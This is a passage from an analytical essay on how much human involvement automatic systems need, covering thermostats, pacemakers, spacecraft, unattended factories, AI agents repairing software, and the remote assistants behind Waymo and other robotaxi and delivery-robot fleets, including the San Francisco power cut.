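| Start it | A caretaker turns the heating on in October | Switches it on |
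| Monitor it | The caretaker looks at the readings | None |
| Assist it | A tenant confirms that a room is empty when the motion detector gives no clear signal | Gives it information |
| Override it | The caretaker shuts off the furnace after smelling gas | Blocks it |
| Maintain it | A repairer replaces a sensor that has drifted | Restores it |
| Change it | An installer adds the weather forecast to its rule | Tunes or redesigns it |
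| Answer for it | The landlord pays for damage from frozen pipes | None |

Most of these jobs are higher-order control, because they act on the controller itself. Monitoring counts as control only if the person watching can also intervene. Accountability for a system doesn't count as control either, since a company can be liable for damage that none of its staff could have prevented.

Machines can do many of the jobs that people do in controlling a system. A motion detector can set a goal, a timer can start the heating, and a protective relay can override a power station. The clearest exception is taking responsibility for the outcome. Bradshaw and colleagues hold that only people can be responsible for consequences and decide how much authority to delegate.

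"In the loop" and "on the loop" are common shorthand for two arrangements of these jobs. A person is *in the loop* if the machine cannot complete an action without that person's help or approval. A person is *on the loop* if the machine acts without waiting for approval while the person monitors it and can override it. Levels 1 to 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale put the person in the loop, and level 6 puts the person on it. Someone who only designed the system or set its target last week is neither in the loop nor on it, but still controls the machine through that earlier choice.

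Usage varies. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021), by Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen, traces "in the loop" to an engineering requirement for a person who could halt the system. Their example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that warnings of a nuclear attack were false alarms. He had 30 minutes to decide, whereas automated systems now act within milliseconds. Leins and Kaspersen argue that "on the loop" can suggest oversight that nobody is able to provide. A person described as "on the loop" may lack the information, time or means to intervene.

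### Three claims about the need for people

The statement that automatic systems will always need people can mean three things.

- The *life-cycle claim*: people must design, set up, maintain and change every automatic system at some time.
- The *standby claim*: people must be available while the system runs, to help when it cannot cope.
- The *override claim*: people must be able to overrule the system at any moment while it runs.

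The standby and override claims can each be true without the other. A machine that never needs help may still have an emergency stop, and a remote adviser may answer a vehicle's requests for information without being able to stop it. People sometimes remove an override on purpose. For example, once bank staff have set a vault's time lock, they cannot open the door early, so a robber gains nothing by threatening them.

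"Must" is also ambiguous. Supporters of the standby claim usually mean that the system would fail without people, which experience can confirm or refute. Supporters of the override claim often mean that it would be wrong to run the system without an override, even if it never failed.

The Defense Science Board wrote that all autonomous systems are "supervised by human operators at some level". On its own, this phrase suggests the standby claim or the override claim, since operators work while a system is running. In the same sentence, the Board also described how software embodies the limits designers have placed on the computer, and setting those limits is life-cycle work. The Board also compared machines with soldiers, who are never fully autonomous either. A soldier on patrol follows orders and rules, often with no officer able to intervene.

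The Board's statement supports the life-cycle claim for all the systems the Board had in view, and the standby claim for many of them during much of a mission. It cannot mean that people must be able to overrule every system at every moment, because the Board also wanted the armed forces to make more use of drones that return to base automatically when they lose communications. Nobody can monitor, assist or override a drone on that flight home. The statement was also written partly to calm fears of uncontrolled machines, and because it describes military equipment in 2012, it cannot show what future equipment will need.

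### Five systems

The life-cycle claim holds for a household thermostat, because it depends on engineers, installers and repairers. The standby claim depends on the weather, even though the controller is the same all year. If the burner fails while a family is on holiday in May, they return to a cool house, but in a hard January frost the pipes may burst, so it is worth asking a neighbour to look in.

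A *pacemaker* sends small electrical pulses to the heart when the heartbeat is too slow. A surgeon implants it, a clinician sets its lowest rate with a programming device, and a surgeon replaces it after roughly ten years because the battery is running down. Between check-ups it works without human help. Holding a magnet over the chest makes most models pace at a fixed rate, but few patients have someone nearby at night who has such a magnet and knows when to use it, so at most moments nobody can overrule the pacemaker. An override within easy reach would protect against some malfunctions, but it would also be easy to misuse.

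A *spacecraft* can be too far away for people to override it in time. When Mars is 225 million kilometres away, a radio signal takes 12.5 minutes to arrive, while a landing takes about seven. By the time engineers on Earth learn that a lander has entered the atmosphere, it has been on the ground for more than five minutes. Bradshaw and colleagues describe NASA's Remote Agent, a program designed to run distant spacecraft because such delays would prevent people from dealing with urgent problems or unexpected scientific opportunities. People can still stand by for slower problems. A spacecraft that detects a fault can shut down most of its equipment, point its antenna at Earth and wait for instructions. Any claim that people are standing by should therefore specify a time scale, since it can be true for faults that allow hours or days but false for those that allow seconds.

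Bradshaw and colleagues are sceptical of full autonomy, but they accept that it is reasonable to minimise human involvement in some manufacturing jobs. Suppose an *unattended factory* runs for ten hours each night, random faults stop it on average once every 50 running hours, and it then stays stopped until morning. It will run all night about 82% of the time, and its average running time will be 9.1 hours a night. If stopping is harmless, the owner only has to compare an average loss of about 56 minutes of production a night with a night technician's wages. The standby claim is strongest for systems that have no safe way to stop, such as an aircraft in flight.

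A *robotaxi* can usually stop, though a stationary car may block a road or an ambulance. Its passengers do not have to respond to anything, but the companies employ remote staff to help when a car cannot resolve a situation. The override is weaker than in an ordinary car. Under J3016, a system at Levels 1 to 3 disengages immediately when the user requests it, while one at Levels 4 and 5 may delay, because stopping at once could be dangerous if, for example, a passenger presses the stop button in the middle of a junction. The standard therefore permits vehicles for which the override claim is false, at least for passengers.

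### Whether the life-cycle claim is trivial

The life-cycle claim holds in all five cases, but a critic could call it trivial. People also design and repair bridges and bicycles, so the claim may seem to add nothing to our understanding of automation.

The charge is right about part of the claim. People designed every machine so far at some time in the past, and that would stay true if machines took over all later work. If a factory's machines repaired and redesigned one another for a century without help, a defender of the life-cycle claim could still reply that people had built the first ones. But if that reply were allowed, no possible evidence could count against the claim, and it would be trivial.

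But the claim also covers maintenance and change, and there it could turn out to be false. Adaptive controllers already do some of the tuning, and a spacecraft controller like the one Antsaklis described would take over redesign and perhaps repair. Each job that a machine takes over narrows the claim. The history of people designing and repairing these systems can't show whether some of the work will always need them.

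The claim matters in practice because people easily overlook life-cycle work. Some faults behind the Iberian blackout, such as relays set below the required limits, dated from well before the morning of the collapse. A grid operator that counted only its control-room staff as part of human control would have missed the people whose work had gone wrong.

Companies and armed forces can also misjudge how much of this work there will be. Bradshaw and colleagues describe a US Navy programme based on the belief that more autonomous machines would let large ships sail with smaller crews. They argue that automation changes the work and the expertise it requires, but does not always reduce the number of people needed. The Defense Science Board found that some new capabilities had raised staffing and training costs beyond what the armed forces could sustain.

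## The argument from situations the designers did not foresee

The oldest argument for keeping people in automatic systems is that something the designers did not plan for will eventually happen. It grew out of the 1975 remark about power networks that Bainbridge quotes, in which Bibby and colleagues listed people's jobs as supervision, adjustment, maintenance, expansion and improvement.

*Supervision* means watching the network and stepping in when it departs from the plan, as control-room staff do when they call on slower reserves after a power station fails. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society divides supervision into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning from experience. *Adjustment* changes a setting, such as the voltage at which a relay disconnects a generator. *Maintenance* keeps equipment working as its designers intended, for example by replacing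 a sensor whose readings have drifted. *Expansion* adds lines, power stations and customers, so the old settings may no longer be suitable. *Improvement* replaces a design with a better one, as Spain did when it changed its rules so that renewable plants could help control voltage.

Engineers in other industries drew up similar lists. *The Plight of the Operator* (Forrest and Stark, 1975) lists the jobs of the operator of a ship's machinery as control, surveillance, maintenance, repair and replenishment.

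Only supervision and some of the adjustment have to happen while a power network is running. Engineers can schedule most of the other work weeks or years ahead. Bibby's list therefore supports the life-cycle claim much better than the standby claim. It also doesn't explain why machines couldn't do all five jobs.

Bainbridge argued that a designer who considers operators unreliable will try to eliminate them, but will still leave them "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". The operator ends up with an arbitrary collection of jobs, and the designer may have given little thought to helping with them. Typically, the operator has to watch the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, take over or call someone more experienced.

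Bainbridge expected that people would always have a substantial part in automated systems, because automating some kinds of operation costs more than the product is worth and the public will not accept some dangerous systems without a human component. Neither reason depends on unforeseen situations, and both could weaken as machines get cheaper and more familiar.

### The four premises

The unforeseen enters through the operator's job of dealing with abnormal conditions. Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, restates Bainbridge's reasoning. No system is free of possible failure, so operators will face tasks that the designer never considered automating, or flaws that nobody anticipated. In steps, the argument is:

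1. Engineers design automatic controls for a limited range of conditions.
2. Sooner or later, the world will leave that range.
3. Something must then restore the system or adapt it.
4. Only people can do so.

If all four premises hold for every automatic system, each one will need people at some time, but the argument does not establish how quickly they must arrive. A machine that can wait until Monday for a repairer fits the life-cycle claim, while one that needs help within ten minutes fits the standby claim.

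### Designs have limits

Engineers design for a limited range of situations. *CAPABLE* (Khoshnazar, Dehghani Tezerjani and colleagues, 2026), a study of damaged robot arms, points out that faults differ in the joint affected, the type and the severity, and that there are too many to cover in training. If an arm had seven joints, and each could fail in six ways at three levels of severity, there would be 126 single faults, 6,804 combinations with two faulty joints and 204,120 with three. A fast simulator might get through them all, but it would still cover only the types of fault that somebody had thought of. Bainbridge noted the same limit in training operators, since nobody can simulate an unknown fault.

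Designs also fall short in ordinary work. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) distinguish work as designers imagine it from work as people do it. They cite Cook and Woods's study of operating theatres with new equipment for monitoring patients during heart surgery. To follow rapid changes in blood pressure, technicians had to plug in the cables, label the channels, zero the sensors and rearrange the display before each operation to produce what the staff came to call the "normal" screen.

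Hollnagel and Dekker conclude that no system could function unless people adjusted what they do to make up for gaps in its design. The monitor example supports a narrower conclusion, because people were using the monitor throughout the operation. A pacemaker works for months with nobody compensating for its design.

### Closed environments

Designers can also limit the situations a machine will meet. A factory has walls, a flat floor and parts of known sizes. *Automated airfoil production paves way to the smart factory* (Weidemann, 2022), an article in the magazine of the German engine maker MTU, describes a system built to make engine parts for up to 66 hours without human intervention, enough to cover a weekend. A robot clamps each blank and loads it into one of five machines, which grind and measure it. The machines correct some of their own errors, and planned maintenance reduces the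 risk of breakdowns.

VnExpress' *No lights, no workers*, citing CNN Money, reports that by 2003 robots at a plant of the Japanese company Fanuc could build about 50 other robots a day and run unsupervised for up to a month.

How long a factory can run alone depends on how rarely something stops it. If stoppages come at random, on average once every *M* hours, the chance of getting through *T* hours without one is

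e^(−*T*/*M*).

To have a 95% chance of running through a 66-hour weekend without a stoppage, a factory must average about 1,290 hours, or 54 days, between stoppages. A 30-day month requires an average of about 1.6 years, and thirty years requires nearly 600 years, which no factory can expect of its machines. It is therefore safe to assume that conditions will go outside the range the designers planned for at some point in a plant's life, though they often won't during a given weekend.

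A factory with an empty floor can still have people on duty. People's Daily Online's Japanese edition (2026) describes a Chinese mining company's "dark factory" whose staff can control the whole process from a centre two kilometres away. All About Industries, a trade publication, reported in December 2025 that two parts of Xiaomi's new air-conditioner factory in Wuhan run without human intervention "under normal conditions", a claim that doesn't cover situations the designers did not foresee. Siemens' *Lights-out factory* says that unattended production is easy for a standard product on a fixed schedule and gets harder as the number of variants grows.

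Much of the human work that remains in these factories is foreseen. At MTU, employees fill the racks with blanks and change the grinding wheels by hand. In a newer MTU plant, which *The future of turbine disk production* (Weidemann, 2025) calls fully automated "with just a few exceptions", a person still removes the rough edges from each disk with a robot's help. Grinding wheels wear out predictably, and people change them because MTU has not automated the job. Tasks like this are left over in Bainbridge's sense. The staff of the newer plant also troubleshoot and judge whether the processes are stable, and this work does involve some situations that nobody foresaw.

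### Stopping and stabilising

The premise that something must restore or adapt the system conflates the need to keep the plant safe now with the need to get it working again later. A machine that can stop safely meets the first need by itself, and the second can often wait.

Khoshnazar and colleagues write that the usual practice is to halt a faulty robot arm. Halting it is safe but costly if the repair is slow or the robot is hard to reach. If the robot is cheap enough, nobody has to repair it.

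Bainbridge wrote that the response to a failure should depend on whether the process can stop and how much time there is to act. She recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. An aircraft in flight cannot shut down, so something has to stabilise it first.

| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| Shutdown is simple and cheap | Shut down automatically |
| The process can be left for several minutes | A person can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand |
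| There is less time, but the types of failure are well understood | A person buys time with responses practised on a realistic simulator |
| The response takes more actions than a person has time for | Machines do some and a highly practised operator does the rest |
| The failure takes seconds and gives no warning | Provide a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs |

Bainbridge added that some failures, such as some in a nuclear reactor, take only seconds, and that if no reliable automatic response to them is possible and the consequences are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. This is a problem for anyone who uses the argument to support the standby claim, because unforeseen failures are most dangerous when they are fast and the system cannot stop, and a person cannot respond to those quickly enough to help. The final cascade of the Iberian blackout, for example, was too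 fast for control-room staff to stop.

An automatic system cannot always deal with an unforeseen situation by stopping. It must first detect that something is wrong, and a fault the designers did not foresee may not trigger any alarm. Some plants also remain dangerous after they stop. For example, a nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so its cooling must keep working.

### Machines that adapt and repair

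The argument depends mostly on the premise that only people can restore or adapt a system. Martin, Kivinen and colleagues (1991) defended a strong version of this premise in *Appropriate Automation Integrating Technical, Human, Organizational, Economic and Cultural Factors*. The group, which included Rijnsdorp, co-author of the 1975 paper with Bibby, held that people must make the final decisions where surprises can become matters of life and death, because people can deal with unfamiliar and unexpected situations. They also argued that programs that rely on rules of thumb can always produce wrong answers, and that no computer can recognise an object with certainty.

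But people also rely on rules of thumb and misidentify objects. Martin and colleagues' own example is the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. Martin and colleagues blame equipment too complex for the people in charge to cope with under stress. That is a good criticism of the equipment, but people still made the final decision, which was wrong.

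The simplest mechanical alternative to a human rescuer is *redundancy*, or spare parts that take over from failed ones. It works well against worn parts but does little when the designers misunderstood a situation, because every copy shares the same design error. Suppose a flight computer fails on one flight in 1,000. Three computers that fail independently will all fail on one flight in a billion. But if 1% of failures come from a design error that all three share, they will all fail on about one flight in 100,000, and adding more copies will not improve that rate.

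A controller that learns can do more. Khoshnazar and colleagues used a seven-jointed arm controlled by a large network that turns camera images and instructions into movements. They left the network unchanged and added a small controller, which compares each joint's recent commands with its actual movements to estimate what the arm can still do. It then adds a limited correction to the network's commands.

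During training, the researchers locked four of the joints, one at a time, but never the third. They then locked the third joint in 28 simulated tasks. The unaided network succeeded in 24.8% of attempts, and the corrected one in 59.3%. A correcting controller of the same size that did not treat the joints separately scored 17.4 percentage points lower. The method also worked on a physical arm whose joints they locked through software.

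*Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) reports a similar result for a simulated running robot. A controller that corrected itself during the run improved the robot's performance across all the fault types and severities tested, though it had not trained on any of them. The damaged drone in van Beers and colleagues' experiment had no such mechanism.

These machines coped with faults that were missing from their training, which refutes the claim that only people can adapt a system. But the researchers had partly foreseen the faults, since they knew that joints fail and designed the controller to measure how well each joint responds. The corrected arm still failed in about four attempts out of ten. It also works around a broken motor without repairing it, so somebody eventually has to replace the motor.

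Machines now do some software repairs. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) put faults into running business applications and gave AI agents, language models that can operate a computer, up to an hour to fix them. A repair counted only if the service recovered while traffic continued, the fix held after a restart or a repeat of the trigger, and the agent stayed within its permitted scope. The best agent succeeded in 64.3% of trials.

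An agent that finds a fault may still fail to fix it. In *SREGym* (2026), another test on live software, agents fixed 68% to 89% of the failures they diagnosed correctly. They also fixed 22% to 62% of the failures they diagnosed wrongly, by watching the system and trying again. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) tested agents on faults that arrived continuously and overlapped. The agents often located the faults but rarely repaired them in time as the load increased.

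A defender of the argument can reply that machines that repair other machines also have a limited range, so the four premises apply to them too. For example, the robot arm's correcting controller can change a command by no more than a tenth of its maximum. This is true, but people have a limited range too, so if every such repairer needs another repairer, the chain doesn't have to end with a human.

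### Comparing failure rates

People and machines both sometimes fail in unforeseen situations, so what matters is how often each does. Fu and colleagues cite one direct comparison, Chen and colleagues' *DBA-Bench* (2026), in which human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of faulty databases and the best automated system 17.9%, so the system failed about twelve times as often. This is strong evidence that skilled people still had a large advantage at this work in 2026. However, the benchmark covers only faults that researchers had thought of and could reproduce, and its percentages are not comparable with those for *Incident-Arena*, which set different tasks.

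Bainbridge observed that people can be impressive problem solvers but are less effective under time pressure. A result from database repair is therefore weak evidence of how people would handle an emergency in a cockpit. People who seldom have to intervene may also lose the skill to do so.

A person on standby sees only the cases the machine cannot handle, so overall failure rates are not enough to decide whether to have one. Suppose a machine repairs 64 faults in every 100, and a person can repair half of the other 36. The person adds 18 repairs, even if the machine would repair more of the full 100 than the person would. But if the person also interferes with repairs that were going well and spoils more than 18 of them, the two together repair fewer faults than the machine alone.

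The value of a human standby therefore depends on whether people and machines fail in the same cases. An experienced technician may smell burning that no sensor detects. If a control program and its operator rely on the same faulty gauge, the operator may add nothing. Bainbridge observes that people are left with the cases designers found hard to automate. These may be hard for people too.

### Where the argument holds

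The life-cycle claim still holds for any system that must keep working after its parts wear out or its surroundings change, because machines cannot yet do all the maintenance, expansion and improvement, though this may change. The standby claim holds for only some kinds of system.

| System | Is a person needed on standby? |
|---|---|
| Closed environment, safe to stop, such as an unattended factory | No, if the owner can accept the lost production |
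| Open environment, safe to stop, such as a delivery robot | Only if delays or blocked paths cost more than the staff |
| Unsafe to stop, with minutes or hours to respond, such as an aircraft in flight or a grid after a collapse | Yes, while people can resolve cases that machines cannot |
| Unsafe to stop, with seconds to respond, such as a grid during a voltage cascade | A person cannot help in time; it needs automatic protection |

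The argument for standby staff is therefore strongest when a failure is too urgent to leave until morning but unfolds slowly enough for a person to understand it. This argument can weaken as a system improves. A better fallback would make a delivery robot safer to leave alone, and a better repair program would leave fewer cases for its operator.

Unforeseen situations give much less support to the override claim. A technician who restarts a stopped machine is helping it rather than overriding it. An override matters when a machine has left its operating range, has not detected this, and keeps running, like an arm that keeps trying to put a plate in a drawer after one of its motors has stalled. An independent protective control could cut the power if the designers had foreseen which measurement would reveal the problem. If they had not, a bystander with a stop button might prevent some damage.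 That is a good reason to fit the button, but many machines can safely run when nobody is there to press it.

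## How much human work driverless vehicles still need

Robotaxis and delivery robots can usually stop safely, so their need for people on standby depends on how often they stop and how much trouble a stopped vehicle causes. Enough of these vehicles are now in use to check this against real figures, although the companies keep some of the most useful figures secret.

### The fleets in 2026

The world had about 8,000 commercial robotaxis in roughly 20 cities after 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to International Energy Agency figures in Salvador's *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (2026). Waymo, Google's sister company, runs the largest fleet in the United States. It had 3,000 cars in February 2026, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026), and 4,000 in October, according to DiMauro's *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*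 (2026). It plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027.

Waymo does not publish the number of cars in each city. Bloomberg estimates that it has over 1,200 in San Francisco, over 900 in Los Angeles and over 500 in Phoenix, with the rest in ten other metropolitan areas, as reported in Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026). In California, the cars completed 1,528,823 rides with no driver in September 2026, according to state data in Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). Waymo's cars drove nearly half their miles there without a passenger.

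Other American fleets are smaller or newer. Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025. Fourteen months later, in August 2026, Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the fleet seemed to be running without supervision.

### Advice and remote driving

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about the people who help their vehicles from a distance. In their replies, the companies distinguished two kinds of help. In *remote assistance*, a person gives the vehicle information or advice while the vehicle keeps driving itself. In *remote driving*, a person steers and brakes over a radio link.

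*Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes remote assistance for driverless trucks. A truck that comes to an unusual road closure can request help, and a specialist suggests what to do. The truck acts on the suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, it should make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the motorway.

The distinction matters because of delay. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 250 milliseconds between a car and an assistant abroad. At 30 mph, a car travels 3.4 metres in that time. A remote driver would see the view from 3.4 metres back, and if the command took as long to return, the car would travel 6.7 metres before it began to brake. As with the long shower pipe, corrections arrive late, but here a late correction can kill someone. An assistant who suggests a way around a parked lorry is outside this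 control loop, because the car does its own braking.

The companies give their remote staff different powers.

| Company | What remote staff can do | Can they drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | No, but a few can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph |
| Zoox | Assess a scene and suggest paths | No |
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information and advice | No |
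| May Mobility | Suggest or approve manoeuvres outside the vehicle's usual behaviour | No |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, nudge the car or restart its systems | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph |

Waymo told Markey in a letter that its assistants do not watch the cars. A car sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, and an available assistant answers within seconds on average. Cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone answers. The assistant may only need to check whether the car is clean, or may suggest a path around an obstacle. A more experienced team in the US deals with collisions, the police and towing. At the time of the letter, Waymo had never used the 2 mph tool outside training.

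All seven companies stated that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on the companies' replies, casts doubt on this. It cites a case that the National Transportation Safety Board investigated, in which a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from an assistant and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out. A car can refuse a path that leads into a cyclist because its own sensors detect the cyclist, but it has less protection against a wrong answer to a question its sensors could not settle.

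### What 70 assistants amount to

Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, roughly half of them in the Philippines. That is one for every 43 of its 3,000 cars. But staffing one position day and night takes 168 hours of work a week, or about four people working 40 hours each. Keeping 70 assistants on duty therefore takes nearly 300 employees, or about one for every ten cars.

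None of the seven companies would disclose how often its vehicles get human help. Waymo calls its rate a trade secret but says requests per mile have fallen materially. Waymo's 70 people on duty around the clock provide about 706,000 minutes of staff time a week, and its cars complete over 400,000 rides a week. The average ride therefore takes less than 1.8 minutes of an assistant's time. The true figure must be lower, because the 70 include the team for collisions and assistants spend part of each shift waiting for requests.

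A human driver is busy for the whole trip. If Waymo's cars average 15 mph, covering their 4 million miles a week would take about 1,600 drivers at the wheel around the clock. By that estimate, Waymo has one assistant on duty for every 23 drivers an ordinary taxi fleet would need for the same miles. This is a large saving of labour, but the estimate leaves out everyone who works on the cars in person.

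### Why the average does not set the staffing

This example uses invented numbers to show how a company might decide how many assistants it needs. Suppose 1,000 cars are on the road and each makes one request an hour that takes an assistant one minute. That is 1,000 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep about 17 assistants busy on average (1,000/60). If each car makes six such requests an hour, the company needs an average of 100 assistants to handle them.

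A company with exactly 17 assistants would often leave cars waiting, because requests arrive unevenly. If the cars get into difficulty independently of one another, 30 assistants would be enough except for about a thousandth of the time. Demand varies proportionally less in larger fleets, so 10,000 cars would need about 210 assistants for the same level of service, or 21 per thousand cars.

But many cars in one city can get into difficulty at the same time, because they run the same software on the same streets and a single event can affect all of them. The table shows how long it would take to answer 1,000 cars that each requested a minute of help at the same moment.

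| Assistants on duty | Time until the last car has its answer |
|---|---|
| 17 | 59 minutes |
| 30 | 33 minutes |
| 70 | 14 minutes |
| 100 | 10 minutes |
| 500 | 2 minutes |

The problem gets worse if its cause persists. Suppose there are 30 assistants, and each car needs help every ten minutes of driving. The assistants answer 30 cars a minute, so each of the 1,000 cars gets an answer about once in 33 minutes. It spends ten of those minutes driving, one getting help and the other 22 waiting. At any moment about 670 cars are stopped in the street waiting for help, not counting the cars stuck behind them.

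To answer everyone within two minutes, a company would need 500 people on each shift, and nearly all of them would have nothing to do on a normal day. The number of assistants therefore depends mainly on how bad a simultaneous failure the company prepares for. A larger fleet in the same city only makes the queue longer.

### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday, 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company had programmed its cars to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops. In some cases the cars also had to request confirmation from a human assistant, a precaution dating from the early days of the service.

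The precaution had worked in smaller power cuts. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions successfully, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and the delayed answers worsened the existing congestion. Waymo suspended the service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, reported in its summary of a public hearing on 2 March 2026 that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes. That number may count stops rather than cars, since Bloomberg's estimate for the city's whole fleet nine months later was a little over 1,200. At least 63 times, somebody had to go out and retrieve a car by hand. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and cars got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. At the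 hearing, Waymo apologised but would not disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many cars it had per remote operator.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this did not look like a software failure in the cars, and called it an "operational management failure". According to an article from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others. An assistant who treats each car separately may free one that has nowhere to go until the car in front moves, so a person or a program has to look at the whole jam.

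According to the argument from unforeseen situations, people will rescue machines when something happens that the designers didn't plan for. In San Francisco, the designers had planned for a dark traffic light, but not for hundreds at once. The people on standby then added to the problem, because many cars were waiting for answers that arrived late. Waymo responded mainly by reducing how much its cars need people. It began sending the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also told the hearing that it had increased training for its emergency hotline staff and set up a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

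Managers at Zoox watch how busy the remote staff are and, if necessary, call in more staff, pass work to another centre or put fewer cars on the road. Reducing the number of cars works well when demand for remote help builds up gradually, but it is less useful in a power cut, which affects cars already in traffic.

Another stoppage followed the fireworks in San Francisco on 4 July 2026. Heavy traffic in the Presidio, a large park by the Golden Gate Bridge, trapped dozens of Waymo cars, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Some ran out of power and needed towing. Another drove over a lit firework with passengers on board, though nobody was hurt. The stoppage affected a few per cent of the city's fleet, much less than in December, but more remote assistants could not have solved it, because a car with a flat battery needs a tow truck,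 which has to get through the same traffic.

### Rules for remote staff

*Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie contacted the state about what could be done after the July stoppage. The federal government had no standards for remote assistance when Senator Markey's office wrote its report, and *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (Axios, 2026) reports that he called for such standards. Federal regulators do require companies to report crashes, and they attached training and reporting conditions to an exemption that lets Zoox demonstrate its vehicles with remote guidance.

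California goes further. Its motor vehicle department has training requirements for remote staff, which Zoox reports meeting, and state law covers how companies must communicate with emergency services. In 2023 an industry consortium published a voluntary guide that limits remote assistance to information and advice and leaves the driving to the vehicle. The certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme in 2025 and confirmed that it followed the guide.

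Markey's office objects most strongly to Waymo's overseas staff, who hold Philippine driving licences rather than American ones. Waymo replies that it trains them in local road rules and keeps the most complex tasks in the US. Testing whether assistants know the rules that apply to the scenes on their screens, such as the one about school buses, would be a better safeguard than either country's licence.

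None of this shows how many assistants a company must have. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, argued after the power cut that regulators should control how companies use remote help, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). The illustration above suggests what such a rule could specify. A fixed number of cars per assistant would be easy to check but would reveal little about how a company would handle a mass stoppage. A rule could instead limit how long a stopped car may block a lane, and include a test in which many cars request help at once. Companies could then meet the limit with more staff or better software.

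### Where the driver's other work goes

Robotaxis redistribute work among other roles, according to Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston's *A Systems Perspective on AI-Driven Labor Transitions* (2026). The researchers studied taxi services as whole systems of work, using observation, interviews, archives and government data on occupations, and found three patterns.

*Distributing* splits the tasks of an old job among several roles. A taxi driver also cleans the car, fuels it and answers passengers' questions, and a robotaxi company can give these tasks to depot workers and a telephone team. *Consolidating* combines tasks into a new or larger job. *Scaffolding* creates roles that support the automatic system, such as remote assistant. The study does not estimate how many people the industry will employ.

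Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston (2024) modelled and compared the costs of ordinary taxis and robotaxis in *Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services*. Earlier simulations had often set a robotaxi's labour cost at zero. They found that frontline jobs would fall by 57% to 76%, so a taxi service with 1,000 frontline workers would still need 240 to 430 after automation. The remaining jobs would tend to pay more, and labour would still be a significant cost.

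These percentages come from a model that depends on assumptions about how many cars each worker can support, but they are a better guide to how much human work is left than the count of 70 assistants. In its letter, Waymo lists mechanics, electricians, cleaners, security guards and the professional drivers who test its technology, and describes the assistants as a relatively small part of the staff behind the fleet. Most of the work on the list falls under the life-cycle claim, since depot staff can clean or repair a car when it is off the road. Remote assistants, towing crews and hotline staff have to be on duty while the cars are running.

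### What 99.2% leaves out

Delivery robots that travel on pavements are slower and lighter than cars, so stopping is safer for them. Woowa Brothers has run such robots for its Baemin service in Seoul for two years. *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026) cites a Korea Times report that they covered 99.2% of their distance without human intervention. The figure comes from the company's own tally, not an independent study.

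The 99.2% figure is a percentage of distance, which is a poor measure of human work because the same percentage can cover very different numbers of interventions. On a one-kilometre delivery, the other 0.8% is eight metres. If a typical intervention lasts eight metres, say to cross a road, then every delivery needs one. If it lasts 80 metres, only one delivery in ten needs an intervention, and if it lasts two metres, each delivery needs four.

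The score also doesn't account for time. A robot that waits at a kerb for ten minutes for an operator travels no distance, so the wait doesn't lower the score. An operators' tally would also leave out help from passers-by. Rojas describes a study of online videos in which seven pedestrians pushed stuck robots.

The staffing figures are more informative than the distance figure. Interventions per delivery fell to about an eighth, and one operator now supervises more than 20 robots, up from two or three. The two changes are consistent, since eight times 2.5 is 20. An operator with 20 robots can give each one an average of at most three minutes an hour, so people may still be helping for up to 5% of the time, even though they account for only 0.8% of the distance.

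Operators of such robots can also take over and drive them remotely. A delay of a quarter of a second matters much less at walking pace than at the speed of a car. Serve Robotics, which has more than 2,000 robots in the US, announced in December 2026 that a new navigation model had cut interventions by a third. We can't tell from this how many people the company needs, because we don't know how many interventions there were before.

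### Trains without drivers

Driverless metros have a longer history than driverless cars and an easier environment. Fences, tunnels and often platform doors keep other traffic and most people off the track, so trains encounter few of the unexpected events that happen on a city street. Vancouver's SkyTrain has run without drivers since the 1980s, but staff in a control centre still watch the line, and attendants move between trains and stations to help passengers and deal with faults.

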